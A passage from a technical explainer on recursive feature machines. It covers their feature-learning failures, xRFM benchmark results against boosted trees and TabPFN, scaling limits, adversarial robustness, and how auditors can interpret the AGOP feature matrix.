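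Accuracy on new pairs stayed near zero for about the first eight rounds, then rose quickly to 100%. Researchers call this kind of delayed success "grokking" and had mostly studied it in neural networks. The error on new pairs was also flat at first, so it gave no warning of the jump. An analyst who stopped after five rounds would reasonably have concluded that the method had failed.

The feature matrix had been improving all along. In the final matrix, the block that links a to b is circulant: each row copies the row above, shifted by one place. In some cases the pattern runs along the opposite diagonals. Such a 61-by-61 block contains only 61 different values instead of 3,721. Mallinar and colleagues measured how far the block was from this pattern and found that it got steadily closer from the earliest rounds. But an analyst has to know the right pattern in advance to use this measure.

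The circulant pattern suits the problem because addition on a clock works the same way from any starting point. Mallinar and colleagues proved that a kernel with circulant features can solve the task by converting the numbers into waves, which turns adding numbers into adding angles. The exact values in the matrix hardly matter, since an ordinary kernel learned the task easily when they gave it random circulant features.

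For multiplication, the learned matrix at first looked disordered. Rearranging its rows and columns by powers of 2 revealed the pattern. This order runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 3 and so on, with each number double the last on the 61-hour clock. Multiplying two powers of 2 adds their exponents, so in this order multiplication becomes addition. The RFM had found the right features, but a person would have needed some number theory to recognise them.

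### Training data with a symmetry

Tomàs and colleagues confirmed that a random half of the pairs was enough for an RFM to reach 100% accuracy on the rest. They then trained it on 3,660 pairs, holding out only the 61 in which both numbers are the same, such as (7, 7). Accuracy on the held-out pairs was 0%.

The problem was the symmetry of the training set. For every pair such as (3, 8), it also contained (8, 3). Moving a single random pair from the training set to the test set broke the symmetry, and accuracy with the Gaussian kernel rose from 0% to 98%. The quadratic kernel required moving more pairs, with accuracy reaching 62% after 100 and 91% after 200. Moving pairs together with their mirror images preserved the symmetry, and accuracy stayed near zero however many pairs were moved.

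The feature matrix explains the result. It contained almost nothing except the rule that a + b = b + a. This rule connects every training pair to another, but it doesn't help with (7, 7), because swapping the numbers gives the same pair.

The RFM also mispredicted a pair when only that pair was held out. Every pair is its own mirror image under one of the clock's other reflections, so removing it leaves a training set that is symmetric under that reflection. Leave-one-out testing, which repeatedly trains on all the examples except one, would therefore make the RFM look useless on a task it can learn perfectly from half the data.

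Exact symmetry of this kind is probably rare in practice. Holding out a random validation set would usually break it, and Tomàs and colleagues point out that symmetries don't completely describe the target in most datasets. They also haven't proved why the failure occurs. Still, the RFM failed on a clean dataset that covered 98% of all possible cases, so plenty of accurate data doesn't guarantee good features.

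### Wrong labels and missing examples

Errors in the data are a more ordinary cause of failure. In *K-Inverse-RFM*, a master's thesis, Gil Pasternak trained RFMs and neural networks on half of the pairs for p = 61, after corrupting between 2% and 32% of the training labels. The networks stayed above 80% accuracy on the test pairs. The RFMs' accuracy fell quickly, and at 32% corruption it was 68 percentage points below the networks'.

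To find out which step had failed, Pasternak took the features from the first layer of a network trained with 16% corrupted labels and used them in an ordinary Laplace kernel. This kernel was almost perfectly accurate at every level of corruption and beat the network that supplied the features. Random circulant features also helped considerably. Kernel regression could therefore predict accurately despite the wrong labels if it had good features, so the failure was mainly in the AGOP step.

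A likely reason is that these RFMs used almost no ridge penalty, so they reproduced the wrong labels too. Fitting a wrong label makes the predictor change sharply near that example, which creates steep slopes in directions unrelated to the task. This noise accumulates because the AGOP squares the slopes before averaging them, whereas averaging them directly would cancel some of it.

Missing examples also reduced the RFM's accuracy. When Pasternak drew the training pairs at random with replacement, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, the RFM's accuracy fell sharply while the network's barely changed. Removing the duplicates made almost no difference. The RFM's accuracy depended mainly on the number of different pairs in its training set, and rose almost in proportion to it.

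Pasternak's modified version transforms the labels so that the 61 outputs can share information, averages the AGOP over several rounds, and uses a larger ridge penalty. Under label corruption, it closed 64% of the gap to neural networks on average, and it performed about as well as they did until about 14% of the labels were wrong. How much each change contributed is unclear. The thesis tests only small mathematical tasks and reports the highest test accuracy that each model reached, which makes all of them look somewhat better than they would in use.

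### How a bad fit reinforces itself

The linear recursion shows how an early mistake can become permanent. For example, with λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.0001, a bad early fit might leave the direction of a signal of size 1 with a weight of 0.01 instead of 1. The outcome then depends on whether M is the square root of the AGOP, as in the earlier example, or the full AGOP, where s = f² + ε.

| Update | Starting weight | First fit | Second fit | Third fit | Fourth fit | Limit |
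|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 1 | 0.909 | 0.901 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Square root | 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.478 | 0.827 | 0.892 | 0.900 |
| Full AGOP | 1 | 0.909 | 0.892 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.887 |
| Full AGOP | 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.077 | 0.057 | 0.033 | about 0.001 |

The signal recovers within a few rounds with the square root but disappears with the full AGOP, even though the data are perfect and the signal is strong. Squaring turns a small slope into a much smaller weight, which makes the next slope even smaller. A larger safeguard of ε = 0.05 prevents this, and the fitted strength goes from 0.091 to 0.368 to 0.650 and keeps rising.

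The square root doesn't give kernels the same protection. Tomàs and colleagues normally used it, and their RFMs still got stuck. In one experiment with p = 29, they started an RFM from the matrix that a failed run had learned, which contained only the rule that a + b equals b + a. They then trained it on a random half of the pairs. It fitted all of these, but the only new pairs it got right were training pairs with a and b swapped.

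The wrong features persisted because each round largely reproduced them. A kernel that treats (3, 8) and (8, 3) as similar can fit the training data by memorising each pair along with its mirror image. The resulting predictor is sensitive mainly to the directions that M already emphasises, so its AGOP produces much the same M. Accuracy on the training pairs is already perfect, so the next round has no training error to correct.

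Starting from a different matrix can break the cycle. Tomàs and colleagues repeated the experiment that had scored 0%, but started from a matrix that encoded a different reflection, and accuracy on the held-out pairs rose to 100%. The training data had therefore contained enough information the first time. An auditor checking whether a feature matrix is trustworthy should vary the starting matrix as well as the training sample.

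## How accurate are recursive feature machines, and where do they stop scaling?

Researchers designed most of the problems in the previous section to be hard for RFMs. On ordinary tables of data, RFMs have been among the most accurate methods since the first tests. They scale less well to inputs with many thousands of values, such as photographs.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues began with 121 classification tasks that an earlier study had used to compare 179 methods. Most are small, and the average task has 29 columns, though a few have as many as 130,000 rows.

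| Method | Average accuracy | Tasks with at least 95% of the best method's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 85.37% | 86% |
| Same kernel without feature learning | 83.76% | 74% |
| Random forest | 81.96% | 69% |
| Neural network | 79.37% | 54% |

The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was the best of the original 179 methods. The RFM beat it by 3.4 percentage points. The Laplace kernel, which learns no features, beat it by 1.8 points, so feature learning added the other 1.6, mostly on the larger datasets.

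The RFMs took 40 minutes to run on all 121 tasks, and the neural networks took five hours on the same machine. On a second benchmark, RFMs used 3,600 hours of computing and the other methods used 20,000. The neural networks in the first benchmark were plain fully connected ones, though, and neural networks for tabular data have improved a lot since then.

### Too many rows

With 70,000 training rows, the table of similarities in kernel ridge regression has 4.9 billion entries and takes up about 20 GB at four bytes per number. Beaglehole and colleagues found that solving for the weights directly at this size takes more than 40 GB of graphics memory. With 500,000 rows, the table alone would take up 1,000 GB. The time for a direct solve grows with the cube of the number of rows, so doubling the rows makes it take about eight times as long.

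One remedy is to solve for the weights approximately, in many small steps. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did this for their larger datasets. xRFM, which Beaglehole and colleagues released in 2025 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, divides the data instead:

1. Take a random sample of the rows, fit kernel regression to it once, and compute the AGOP.
2. Find the AGOP's top eigenvector, which is the direction along which the predictions change most.
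3. Compute every row's position along this direction, and split the data at the median.
4. Repeat the process on each half until no group has more than 60,000 rows. These final groups are the leaves of the tree.
5. Train a separate RFM in each leaf.

With 500,000 training rows, four rounds of splitting give xRFM 16 leaves of 31,250 rows each. Each leaf's similarity table takes up about 4 GB, and the 16 direct solves together need about 1/256 of the arithmetic of a single solve on all the rows. To price a new house, xRFM follows the splits down to one leaf and uses only that leaf's RFM, so it compares the house with 31,250 training houses instead of 500,000.

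The tree can also learn different features for different parts of the data. Beaglehole and colleagues show this with an artificial target:

- y = x₀(x₁ + x₃ + x₅) when x₀ is positive
- y = x₀(x₉ + x₁₁ + x₁₃) otherwise

The columns are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If the first fit were exact, the average squared slope would be 3 along x₀ and 1.5 along each of the two sums, so the top direction would be x₀. The median of x₀ is about zero, which is where the rule changes, so each leaf then needs only its own three columns and x₀. A single RFM would show that all seven columns are relevant, but not that three of them matter only when x₀ is positive.

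Real data will rarely split this neatly. The median always divides the rows in half, even if the real change affects only a tenth of them. When two similar houses fall on opposite sides of a split, different models predict their prices, each trained on only part of the data. Beaglehole and colleagues acknowledge that splitting can reduce accuracy when one simple rule fits the whole dataset.

They tried to soften the boundaries between leaves by averaging the predictions of up to eight leaves, with more weight on those that suit the new row best. On seven large regression datasets, this lowered the average error only from 0.3446 to 0.3440 and made prediction take more than twice as long. With the same averaging, splitting on the single column a random forest would choose gave an error of 0.3411. The AGOP direction is therefore a reasonable way to split the data, but not clearly the best one.

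xRFM beat the original RFM on five of the seven largest datasets in the main benchmark and lost on the other two. The tree may not account for all of the improvement, because xRFM also searches over more kernels and can use a diagonal feature matrix.

### xRFM against other methods for tables

Beaglehole and colleagues compared xRFM with 31 other methods on the main benchmark, TALENT, which has 300 datasets. The strongest of these methods include gradient-boosted trees, such as CatBoost and XGBoost, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The comparison also includes TabPFN-v2, a foundation model, and RealMLP, a carefully tuned neural network. TabPFN-v2 is a transformer pretrained on many other tables, so it can make predictions on a new table without further training.

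xRFM came first on the 100 regression datasets. The errors below are relative to the spread of the true values, so always predicting the average would score about 1.

| Method | Average rank | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| xRFM | 4.7 | 0.311 |
| TabPFN-v2 | 6.6 | 0.323 |
| CatBoost | 7.8 | 0.336 |
| RealMLP | 8.2 | 0.329 |
| XGBoost | 10.6 | 0.355 |
| Laplace kernel without feature learning | 12.3 | 0.373 |

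xRFM's error is 17% lower than the plain Laplace kernel's, but only 4% lower than TabPFN-v2's. xRFM and TabPFN-v2 were each the single best method on 20% of the datasets, so xRFM's overall lead came from consistently good results.

On the 200 classification datasets, xRFM came third overall. TabPFN-v2 did better on two-class tasks with up to 10,000 rows, averaging 86.4% accuracy to xRFM's 85.6%. On larger two-class tasks, xRFM had the best average rank of any method and averaged 84.5% accuracy to TabPFN-v2's 83.4%. But TabPFN-v2 could not use all the data in those larger tasks, because the benchmark's code limited it to 10,000 rows to fit in memory.

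An organisation that wants a model it can audit may care most about how much accuracy it loses by insisting on xRFM, which a further test by Beaglehole and colleagues roughly measures. For each dataset, they picked whichever of xRFM, XGBoost and CatBoost did best on validation data. Compared with always using xRFM, this slightly raised the average error on 70 regression datasets and lowered it by about 2.5% on 52 datasets with more than two classes. On tables like these, insisting on xRFM loses little accuracy compared with boosted trees.

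Beaglehole and colleagues also tested xRFM on 17 datasets with between 70,000 and 500,000 rows, where the tree is most useful. Among eight methods, it had the lowest error on five of the seven regression datasets. On the ten classification datasets, it was best on three and tied for best on a fourth, but it had the highest error on Higgs and MiniBooNE, both from particle physics. On Higgs, it misclassified 26.4% of examples, while the best neural network misclassified 24.4%.

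The results were weaker on TabArena-Lite, a benchmark of 51 datasets that includes more heavily tuned rivals. If each method counts once, at its best setting, xRFM came sixth of 18 on regression, eighth on tasks with several classes and tenth on two-class tasks. Beaglehole and colleagues place it in the top three for regression, but that ranking leaves out ensembles, which average several models. The sixth-place xRFM is an ensemble, so an auditor would have several sets of feature matrices to read.

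When Beaglehole and colleagues restricted TALENT to the datasets that also appear in TabArena, xRFM still came first on regression and two-class tasks, so the choice of datasets doesn't explain the drop. They suggest that the cause may be the stronger competing models, the different tuning procedure or the scoring, which for classification in TabArena uses the predicted probabilities instead of counting correct answers. So xRFM's lead on TALENT depends partly on how much effort went into the competing models.

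xRFM needs tuning too. With default settings, it scored below a default random forest on TabArena's two-class tasks. Tuning and training took about 366 seconds per 1,000 rows on regression, compared with 2,895 for CatBoost and 6,861 for RealMLP. A single tuned xRFM then needed 0.09 seconds to make 1,000 predictions, about the same as CatBoost. TabDPT, another foundation model, was more accurate but took 8.7 seconds.

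xRFM's developers ran all these comparisons themselves, and newer foundation models have appeared since. Its exact rank at the end of 2026 is therefore uncertain. The results do show that it can compete with well-tuned boosted trees on regression, with a less certain position on classification.

### Too many columns

The tree limits the number of rows in each fit but leaves the number of columns unchanged. The size of the feature matrix M grows with the square of the number of columns.

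| Input | Columns | Entries in M | Memory at 4 bytes per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical table in the first benchmark | 29 | 841 | 3 KB |
| 28×28 greyscale image | 784 | 615,000 | 2.5 MB |
| 96×96 colour image | 27,648 | 764 million | 3 GB |
| 224×224 colour image | 150,528 | 22.7 billion | 91 GB |

The tree makes this worse because every leaf has its own M. For 96×96 colour images, sixteen leaves would need about 49 GB to store their matrices. Computing the matrices also takes a lot of compute, since each round averages an outer product the size of M over all the training images.

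Keeping only the diagonal reduces the matrix for a 96×96 colour image to 27,648 numbers, or about 110 KB. But a diagonal matrix can't represent a contrast between neighbouring pixels, such as an edge, and edges are among the most useful features in a photograph.

Language has the same problem. Suppose a model reads 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, and each position has one column for every word in the vocabulary. The input then has five million columns, and a full M would take 100 TB. A language model avoids this by first converting each word into a much shorter list of numbers, but it learns that conversion jointly with the rest of the model.

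### Images and general-purpose models

Even with unlimited memory, an ordinary RFM would learn only one linear transformation of the raw input, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues compare to the first layer of a neural network. Later layers can build features out of earlier ones, for example by combining edges into a wheel and wheels into a car.

An RFM also ties its features to fixed positions. A convolutional network applies the same small filter across the whole image, so it can recognise a wheel wherever it appears. M has separate entries for each pair of pixels, so an RFM has to learn separately about a wheel in the left corner and one in the right corner.

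These limits matter less when the images are small and the objects are centred. Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28×28 greyscale pictures of clothes, was one of the 17 large datasets in the xRFM tests. xRFM classified 91.1% of the pictures correctly, the best result of the eight methods, but none of the others was a convolutional network. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* reports results for two convolutional networks on the same dataset, 90.5% for LeNet-5, a small early design, and 93.6% for the much larger WideResNet-28-10. The two studies may have divided the data differently, so the comparison is approximate.

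Street View House Numbers is harder because its colour photographs vary more and often include parts of neighbouring digits. In the same study, a Gaussian kernel without feature learning reached 62.6% accuracy, and an RFM with the same bandwidth reached 82.5%. This 20-point gain is much larger than the average gain on tabular data, perhaps because many pixels show background, which a fixed distance measure still counts.

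RFMs were also quick to train on these small images. Training one on Fashion-MNIST took about 100 seconds, compared with 240 for LeNet-5 and 300 for a fully connected network. But the study deliberately used simple datasets on which kernel methods are competitive. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, it tested only pairs of classes, such as deer against trucks.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed extending their approach to convolutional networks and transformers. Researchers have since tried convolutional and multi-layer versions, but nobody appears to have trained an RFM as a general-purpose vision or language model. Researchers have instead used RFMs to probe language models.

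### Small changes designed to cause errors

A model that is accurate on ordinary data can still fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small change chosen to make the model give the wrong answer. In image tests, the attacker can usually change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, called the budget. A budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, which is hard for a person to notice.

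In November 2026, *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* compared kernel models with neural networks under adversarial attacks. The attacker could see the whole model and used its gradients to find the most damaging change to each image. On Fashion-MNIST with a budget of 8/255, a Laplace kernel without feature learning still classified 66% of the images correctly. LeNet-5 classified 27% correctly, and WideResNet-28-10, the most accurate of the three on unaltered images, misclassified almost all of them. The RFM was about as robust as the plain kernel on this dataset.

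A kernel model might look robust to attack only because its gradients are misleading. To check for this, the study also used an attack that needs only the model's outputs. This attack did less damage than the gradient-based one, so misleading gradients probably don't explain the result for RFMs or ordinary kernels.

Feature learning can make a kernel less robust. On two datasets of handwritten characters, the plain kernel withstood attacks better than the RFM, and more rounds of feature learning generally made RFMs easier to attack. The tradeoff is clearest on the house-number dataset.

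| Largest change per pixel | Gaussian kernel | RFM with the same kernel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 82.5% |
| 1/255 | 58.2% | 71.1% |
| 2/255 | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| 4/255 | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| 8/255 | 34.4% | 21.3% |
| 20/255 | 21.3% | 9.8% |

The RFM is more accurate than the plain kernel for changes of up to two brightness steps, but less accurate at four. At eight steps (8/255), it has lost about three quarters of its original accuracy, while the plain kernel has lost less than half.

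The update to M may explain this. It stretches distances in the directions where the output changes fastest, so an attacker who alters an image in those directions moves the image further from the training examples it resembled. The scale of M may also contribute, since it acts like the bandwidth, which the study found affects robustness.

The study describes RFMs as nearly as robust as the kernels they start from, which matches the Fashion-MNIST results better than the results in this table. Still, an RFM was more robust than the other models tested on the house-number dataset, including LeNet-5. In two-class tests on the simpler datasets, RFMs almost always withstood attacks better than fully connected networks.

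Developers can make a neural network more robust by including adversarial examples in its training. The study introduced a similar procedure for kernel models but tested it only on kernels without feature learning. Training one ten-class model this way took about 24 hours, compared with about 30 seconds for ordinary training.

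## What can an auditor learn from the feature matrix?

Because the feature matrix M comes from the predictor's slopes, it shows which input columns the predictions are sensitive to. An auditor can use its diagonal to rank individual columns and its top eigenvectors to see which columns act together.

### Reading the diagonal and the eigenvectors

Suppose a model predicts a house's price as 3b − 2a, where b is its size and a is its distance from the sea. The slopes are 3 for size and −2 for distance everywhere, so the AGOP is:

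| | Distance | Size |
|---|---|---|
| **Distance** | 4 | −6 |
| **Size** | −6 | 9 |

Each diagonal entry is the average squared slope for one column, and size has the largest entry. This ranking depends on the units. Measuring distance in units ten times as large would multiply its slope by 10 and its entry by 100, which would move distance to first place. In their benchmarks, Beaglehole and colleagues rescaled every column to the same spread before training, so each entry referred to a change of one standard deviation.

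The off-diagonal entry is the average product of the two slopes. It is negative here because size and distance have opposite effects on the price. The top eigenvector is the direction with the largest average squared slope, here (−2, 3), which means less distance and more size. The other eigenvector, (3, 2), has an eigenvalue of zero, so a house three units further from the sea and two units larger gets the same predicted price.

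A model that predicted 2a − 3b would have the same matrix, but it would predict lower prices for larger houses. M therefore shows that size and distance have opposite effects, but not which of them raises the price. To find out, the auditor has to change an input and see how the prediction changes.

### Four real datasets

Beaglehole and colleagues read the matrices that xRFM, their tree of RFMs, learned from four real datasets. On California housing, longitude ranked first, which they explain by noting that the state's beaches and major cities are mostly in the west. But either beaches or cities alone could put longitude first. An auditor could test the two explanations by changing a house's coordinates to move it parallel to the coast. If the model is using distance from the sea, the predicted price should hardly change.

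In a dataset of forest plots, where the task was to predict the main tree species, the top-ranked columns were elevation, distance to roads and distance to places where fires had started. Beaglehole and colleagues suggest that climate, roads and fires affect which trees survive. That is plausible, but the ranking doesn't confirm it, because the two distances also help to locate a plot on the map and the model could be using them as rough coordinates.

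The breast cancer dataset contains measurements of cell nuclei from biopsy images. The top column was for the average number of concave points, which earlier medical research had linked to malignancy. In the top eigenvector, the largest entry of the opposite sign was for compactness error, which reflects how much the nuclei vary in compactness. Beaglehole and colleagues take this to suggest that benign cells vary more in compactness than malignant ones.

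That conclusion doesn't follow from the matrix, because a slope describes the effect of changing one column while the others stay fixed. Suppose a model scores malignancy as 2c − e, where c is concavity and e is compactness error. A benign sample with c = 1 and e = 1 scores 1, and a malignant sample with c = 3 and e = 2 scores 4. The malignant sample has the larger e even though the slope for e is negative. To check a claim about the cells, a researcher would have to compare the compactness errors of benign and malignant samples.

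The fourth task was to predict tips for New York taxi rides. The dataset was large enough for xRFM to split it into several leaves, each with its own matrix. Pickup location was important in one leaf and less so in another. The fare code and a transit tax had opposite effects on the predicted tip in one leaf, but not in two others.

These differences are hard to interpret. A fare code is a label for a type of fare, so "increasing" it means little unless the codes are in a useful order. The auditor also needs to know which rides belong to each leaf, but a leaf may have no short description because xRFM splits the data on a weighted sum of columns.

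### How a single matrix can hide a rule

In the artificial dataset that Beaglehole and colleagues used to demonstrate xRFM's tree, the sign of x₀ decides whether x₁, x₃ and x₅ matter or x₉, x₁₁ and x₁₃. Compare this switching rule with a blended rule in which all seven columns matter whatever the sign of x₀:

y = [x₀(x₁ + x₃ + x₅) + |x₀|(x₉ + x₁₁ + x₁₃)] / √2

If the columns are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model fits exactly, the two rules have the same AGOP, including the off-diagonal entries. Their AGOPs differ only when the auditor separates the rows by the sign of x₀. The diagonal entries are then as follows.

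| Rule | Rows | x₀ | x₁, x₃, x₅ (each) | x₉, x₁₁, x₁₃ (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | All | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blended | All | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Switching | x₀ positive | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Switching | x₀ negative | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Blended | Either half | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

xRFM split this dataset on x₀, and its leaf matrices picked out the right columns. With smaller datasets, such as California housing, xRFM learns only one matrix. But the AGOP is an average over rows, so an auditor can compute it separately for any group of houses without retraining the model. The difficulty is knowing which groups to try.

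In the same example, the directions x₁ + x₃ + x₅ and x₉ + x₁₁ + x₁₃ have equal eigenvalues in the matrix for all rows, so any mixture of the two is also an eigenvector. Software could return the sum of all six columns as one "feature" and the difference between the two groups as another. On real data, sampling noise would determine the mixture. An eigenvector is therefore worth interpreting only if its eigenvalue is well separated from the others.

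### Checking a reading by changing the input

The lipstick experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues is the strongest evidence that these readings can be right. The diagonal of the network's AGOP had highlighted the eye region. Replacing that region lowered accuracy by 27.22 percentage points, compared with 3.66 points for replacing the lips.

Common sense would have led an auditor to assume that the network mainly used the lips. The experiment doesn't show what the network was using around the eyes, though eye make-up is an obvious candidate. The size of the edit may also have affected the result, if the eye region was larger than the lips. Replacing an equally large region whose diagonal entries are low would be a useful control.

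In another experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues put a small star in the corner of 1,000 photographs, gold for trucks and black for aeroplanes. The star covered about 0.6% of each picture. A network trained on these photographs relied on the star, and the diagonal of its AGOP highlighted those pixels. The researchers had planted this shortcut, so they could compare the matrix with a known answer. An auditor who found such a pattern in an unfamiliar model could swap the stars and see whether the model then classified trucks as aeroplanes.

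Both models were ordinary neural networks, not RFMs, and the researchers examined them through their AGOPs. The results probably carry over to RFMs to some extent. An RFM also learned to use a star in a similar experiment, and on 12 face-classification tasks the top eigenvector of an RFM's matrix was almost identical to that of a network's first layer. Still, an auditor should repeat this kind of test on the RFM they are auditing.

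### What the matrix leaves out

M describes the distance between inputs, but the prediction also depends on the weights α. If M gives weight only to longitude, the predicted price could rise steadily towards the coast or rise and fall several times, depending on α. The auditor can check which by plotting the prediction against longitude, but when five inputs interact, no single plot shows the whole function.

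The prediction formula is exact, but an xRFM leaf can hold up to 60,000 training examples, which makes the formula too long to serve as an explanation. Large terms can also cancel because some weights are positive and others negative, so a list of the most similar houses doesn't fully explain a price. The proof by Zhu and colleagues implies that a correct M doesn't guarantee a good predictor.

Averaging causes another problem when the position of the useful input varies between examples. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, trained small neural networks to classify shapes in 8×8 images and compared the diagonal of the AGOP with the pixels that made up the shapes. The score was the number of pixels in both the highlighted area and the shape, divided by the number in either. Integrated Gradients, the main alternative, explains one image at a time by adding up slopes along a path from a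 blank image to the real one.

| Task | AGOP diagonal | Integrated Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape in a fixed place, brighter pixels | 0.235 | 0.218 | 0.059 |
| Shape in a fixed place, pixels multiply the background | 0.337 | 0.048 | 0.060 |
| Shape moves and rotates | 0.080 | 0.540 | 0.061 |

When the pixels multiplied a noisy background, averaging over many images removed noise that distorted the results of Integrated Gradients. When the shape moved, averaging spread the signal across the whole image, and the diagonal of the AGOP did little better than chance. The AGOP could highlight eyes in the lipstick experiment because they are in roughly the same place in each photograph. Columns in a table also keep their meaning from row to row, so the method suits tables better than most photographs.

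### Comparison with Shapley values and other scores

Beaglehole and colleagues leave open how well the AGOP compares with other importance scores, such as Shapley values. Shapley values explain a single prediction by giving each column a share of the difference between that prediction and the average one. In the formula 3b − 2a, where size (b) and distance from the sea (a) are independent, a house one unit larger than average and two units further from the sea gets +3 for size and −4 for distance. Its predicted price is therefore one unit below average. Distance matters more for this house, although size has the larger entry in the AGOP. Shapley values also show whether each column raises or lowers the prediction, which the AGOP doesn't.

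Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, made part of this comparison in May 2026, using neural networks instead of RFMs. The study turned the AGOP into a score for single predictions in three steps:

1. Remove the AGOP's weakest directions, those with eigenvalues below 1% of the largest.
2. Multiply the slopes at the chosen input by the trimmed matrix.
3. Multiply each result by the difference between that input and its average.

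The test datasets were artificial and had 20 columns each, of which only five or six affected the answer. The next table shows how much of the total importance each method gave to the irrelevant columns. The methods include SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each prediction.

| Method | Linear rule | Curves and products | Mainly products |
|---|---|---|---|
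| AGOP-based score | 6.6% | 24.4% | 40.2% |
| SHAP | 16.0% | 40.9% | 49.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 24.5% | 45.3% | 52.6% |
| LIME | 17.2% | 61.9% | 62.9% |
| Equal importance for every column | 75% | 75% | 70% |

The AGOP-based score was best on all three, and was at least 300 times faster than SHAP. But for the two nonlinear rules, Katakam defined the right answer as the true rule's slope multiplied by the input, which may favour scores built the same way. This probably doesn't explain its whole lead, because a plain slope-times-input score did worse than SHAP. Even the best score gave 40% of the importance to irrelevant columns on the hardest task, so an auditor could easily draw false conclusions from it.

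The advantage disappeared on real data. Katakam removed the top-ranked columns from two datasets, one on incomes and one on credit-card defaults, then retrained the networks to see how quickly accuracy fell. All five methods gave similar results, with the AGOP-based score last on incomes and third on defaults.

These studies tested scores derived from a network's AGOP, whereas an RFM uses M directly in its predictions, so their results may not hold for RFMs. No published study appears to have compared an RFM's own matrix with Shapley values.

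### When columns carry the same information

On the income data, accuracy unexpectedly rose from 81.5% to about 82% for four of the five methods after Katakam removed the top 5–10% of columns, probably because other columns carried much of the same information. A column can therefore matter a great deal to one trained model and still be unnecessary for the task.

Overlapping columns can also make the ranking unstable. Suppose a table has two nearly identical measures of house size, and their slopes in a linear model must add up to 2. Because of noise in the data, the first fit gives them slopes of 1.1 and 0.9. If M is the diagonal of the AGOP, each update approximately squares the ratio between the slopes, ignoring shrinkage.

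| Fit | Slope of first measure | Slope of second measure |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Second | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Third | 1.38 | 0.62 |
| Fourth | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Fifth | 1.92 | 0.08 |

The second measure now looks almost irrelevant. A different sample of houses could have given first slopes of 0.9 and 1.1, which would have reversed the ranking with almost no change in the predictions. Using the square root of the AGOP instead keeps the ratio roughly constant, so the two measures share the importance and each looks less important than house size really is.

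An auditor can't rule out that a model uses a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, just because that column has a low diagonal entry. The model may be getting the same information from postcodes.

### Scoring RFMs on the four tests

**Readability** depends on the inputs. The diagonal is easy to read when there are only a few dozen columns and they have clear names. Eigenvectors are harder, especially when they mix many columns. If the inputs are pixels or a language model's internal activations, a direction is a list of thousands of unlabeled numbers. Even clean features can be hard to recognize. Mallinar and colleagues had to reorder the matrix for modular multiplication before its pattern appeared.

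RFMs partly pass the *completeness* test. M covers every input direction that affects the distance, but not the weights α or, in xRFM, the splits between leaves. An auditor who reads only the largest entries of M also misses the combined effect of the small ones. Radhakrishnan and colleagues kept only the 2% of pixels with the largest entries in photographs of faces and trained new networks on them, and accuracy generally rose. Those pixels therefore held enough information for the task, although this doesn't prove that the original networks ignored the rest.

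RFMs do well on **control** because an auditor can edit M as well as the inputs. Setting longitude's row and column to zero removes it from the distance. The auditor can then refit α and measure how much the error rises, which takes one linear solve if M stays fixed. In a more demanding version of this test, Mallinar and colleagues gave an ordinary kernel random matrices with the pattern they had identified, and the kernel learned the task. If columns overlap, the auditor should remove related ones together, since the refitted model can otherwise recover the missing information.

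*Stability* is the least certain. Katakam's score matched the right answer about equally well across four random seeds, each with new data and a new network, but this doesn't show whether the same columns came top each time. *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning* (2026), which used SHAP on several kinds of model that predict fibre diameter, argues that accurate models don't necessarily agree on which inputs matter. Tomàs and colleagues showed that moving one training example can change what an RFM learns, though only on a deliberately symmetric dataset.

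An auditor could measure stability directly by training several RFMs on different samples of the data and comparing their matrices. One suitable measure, which Mallinar and colleagues used to follow an RFM's progress during training, treats each matrix as a list of numbers and computes the cosine of the angle between two lists. The cosine is 1 when the lists are proportional. In the example with two measures of house size, the diagonal matrices from the two samples would score close to 0 after the fifth fit, even though the models made nearly the same predictions. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for RFMs retrained on ordinary tables.

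## Can the same calculation make an ordinary neural network readable?

Computing an AGOP requires only a predictor's slopes, so an auditor can compute one for an ordinary neural network, as in the lipstick test. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed that the result closely resembles a matrix calculated from the network's weights. If the two always matched, end-to-end training would learn features by roughly the same rule as an RFM, and the tools for reading an RFM would work on networks that people already use.

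The match is often close but can fail, and it is easy to interpret only in the first layer. For language models, researchers have instead used RFMs as probes that detect chosen concepts in a network's activations.

### The neural feature ansatz

A layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and then usually applies a simple nonlinear function. After the multiplication, the squared distance between two inputs x and z is

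(x − z)ᵀ WᵀW (x − z)

This is the distance formula of an RFM, with WᵀW in place of M. WᵀW therefore shows how strongly the layer stretches each direction in its input.

The neural feature ansatz states that in a trained network, a layer's WᵀW is roughly proportional to the AGOP, or to a power of it. An ansatz is an educated guess about the form of an answer. The AGOP here uses slopes with respect to the layer's input, which is the data for the first layer and the previous layer's output for later layers.

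The house-price formula 3b − 2a, where b is size and a is distance from the sea, shows why training might produce this match. One network described at the start computed p = a + b and q = b − a, then predicted 0.5p + 2.5q. Its WᵀW has 2 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere, so it gives size and distance equal weight. The formula's AGOP, as before, has 4 and 9 on its diagonal and −6 off it, so the ansatz fails for this network.

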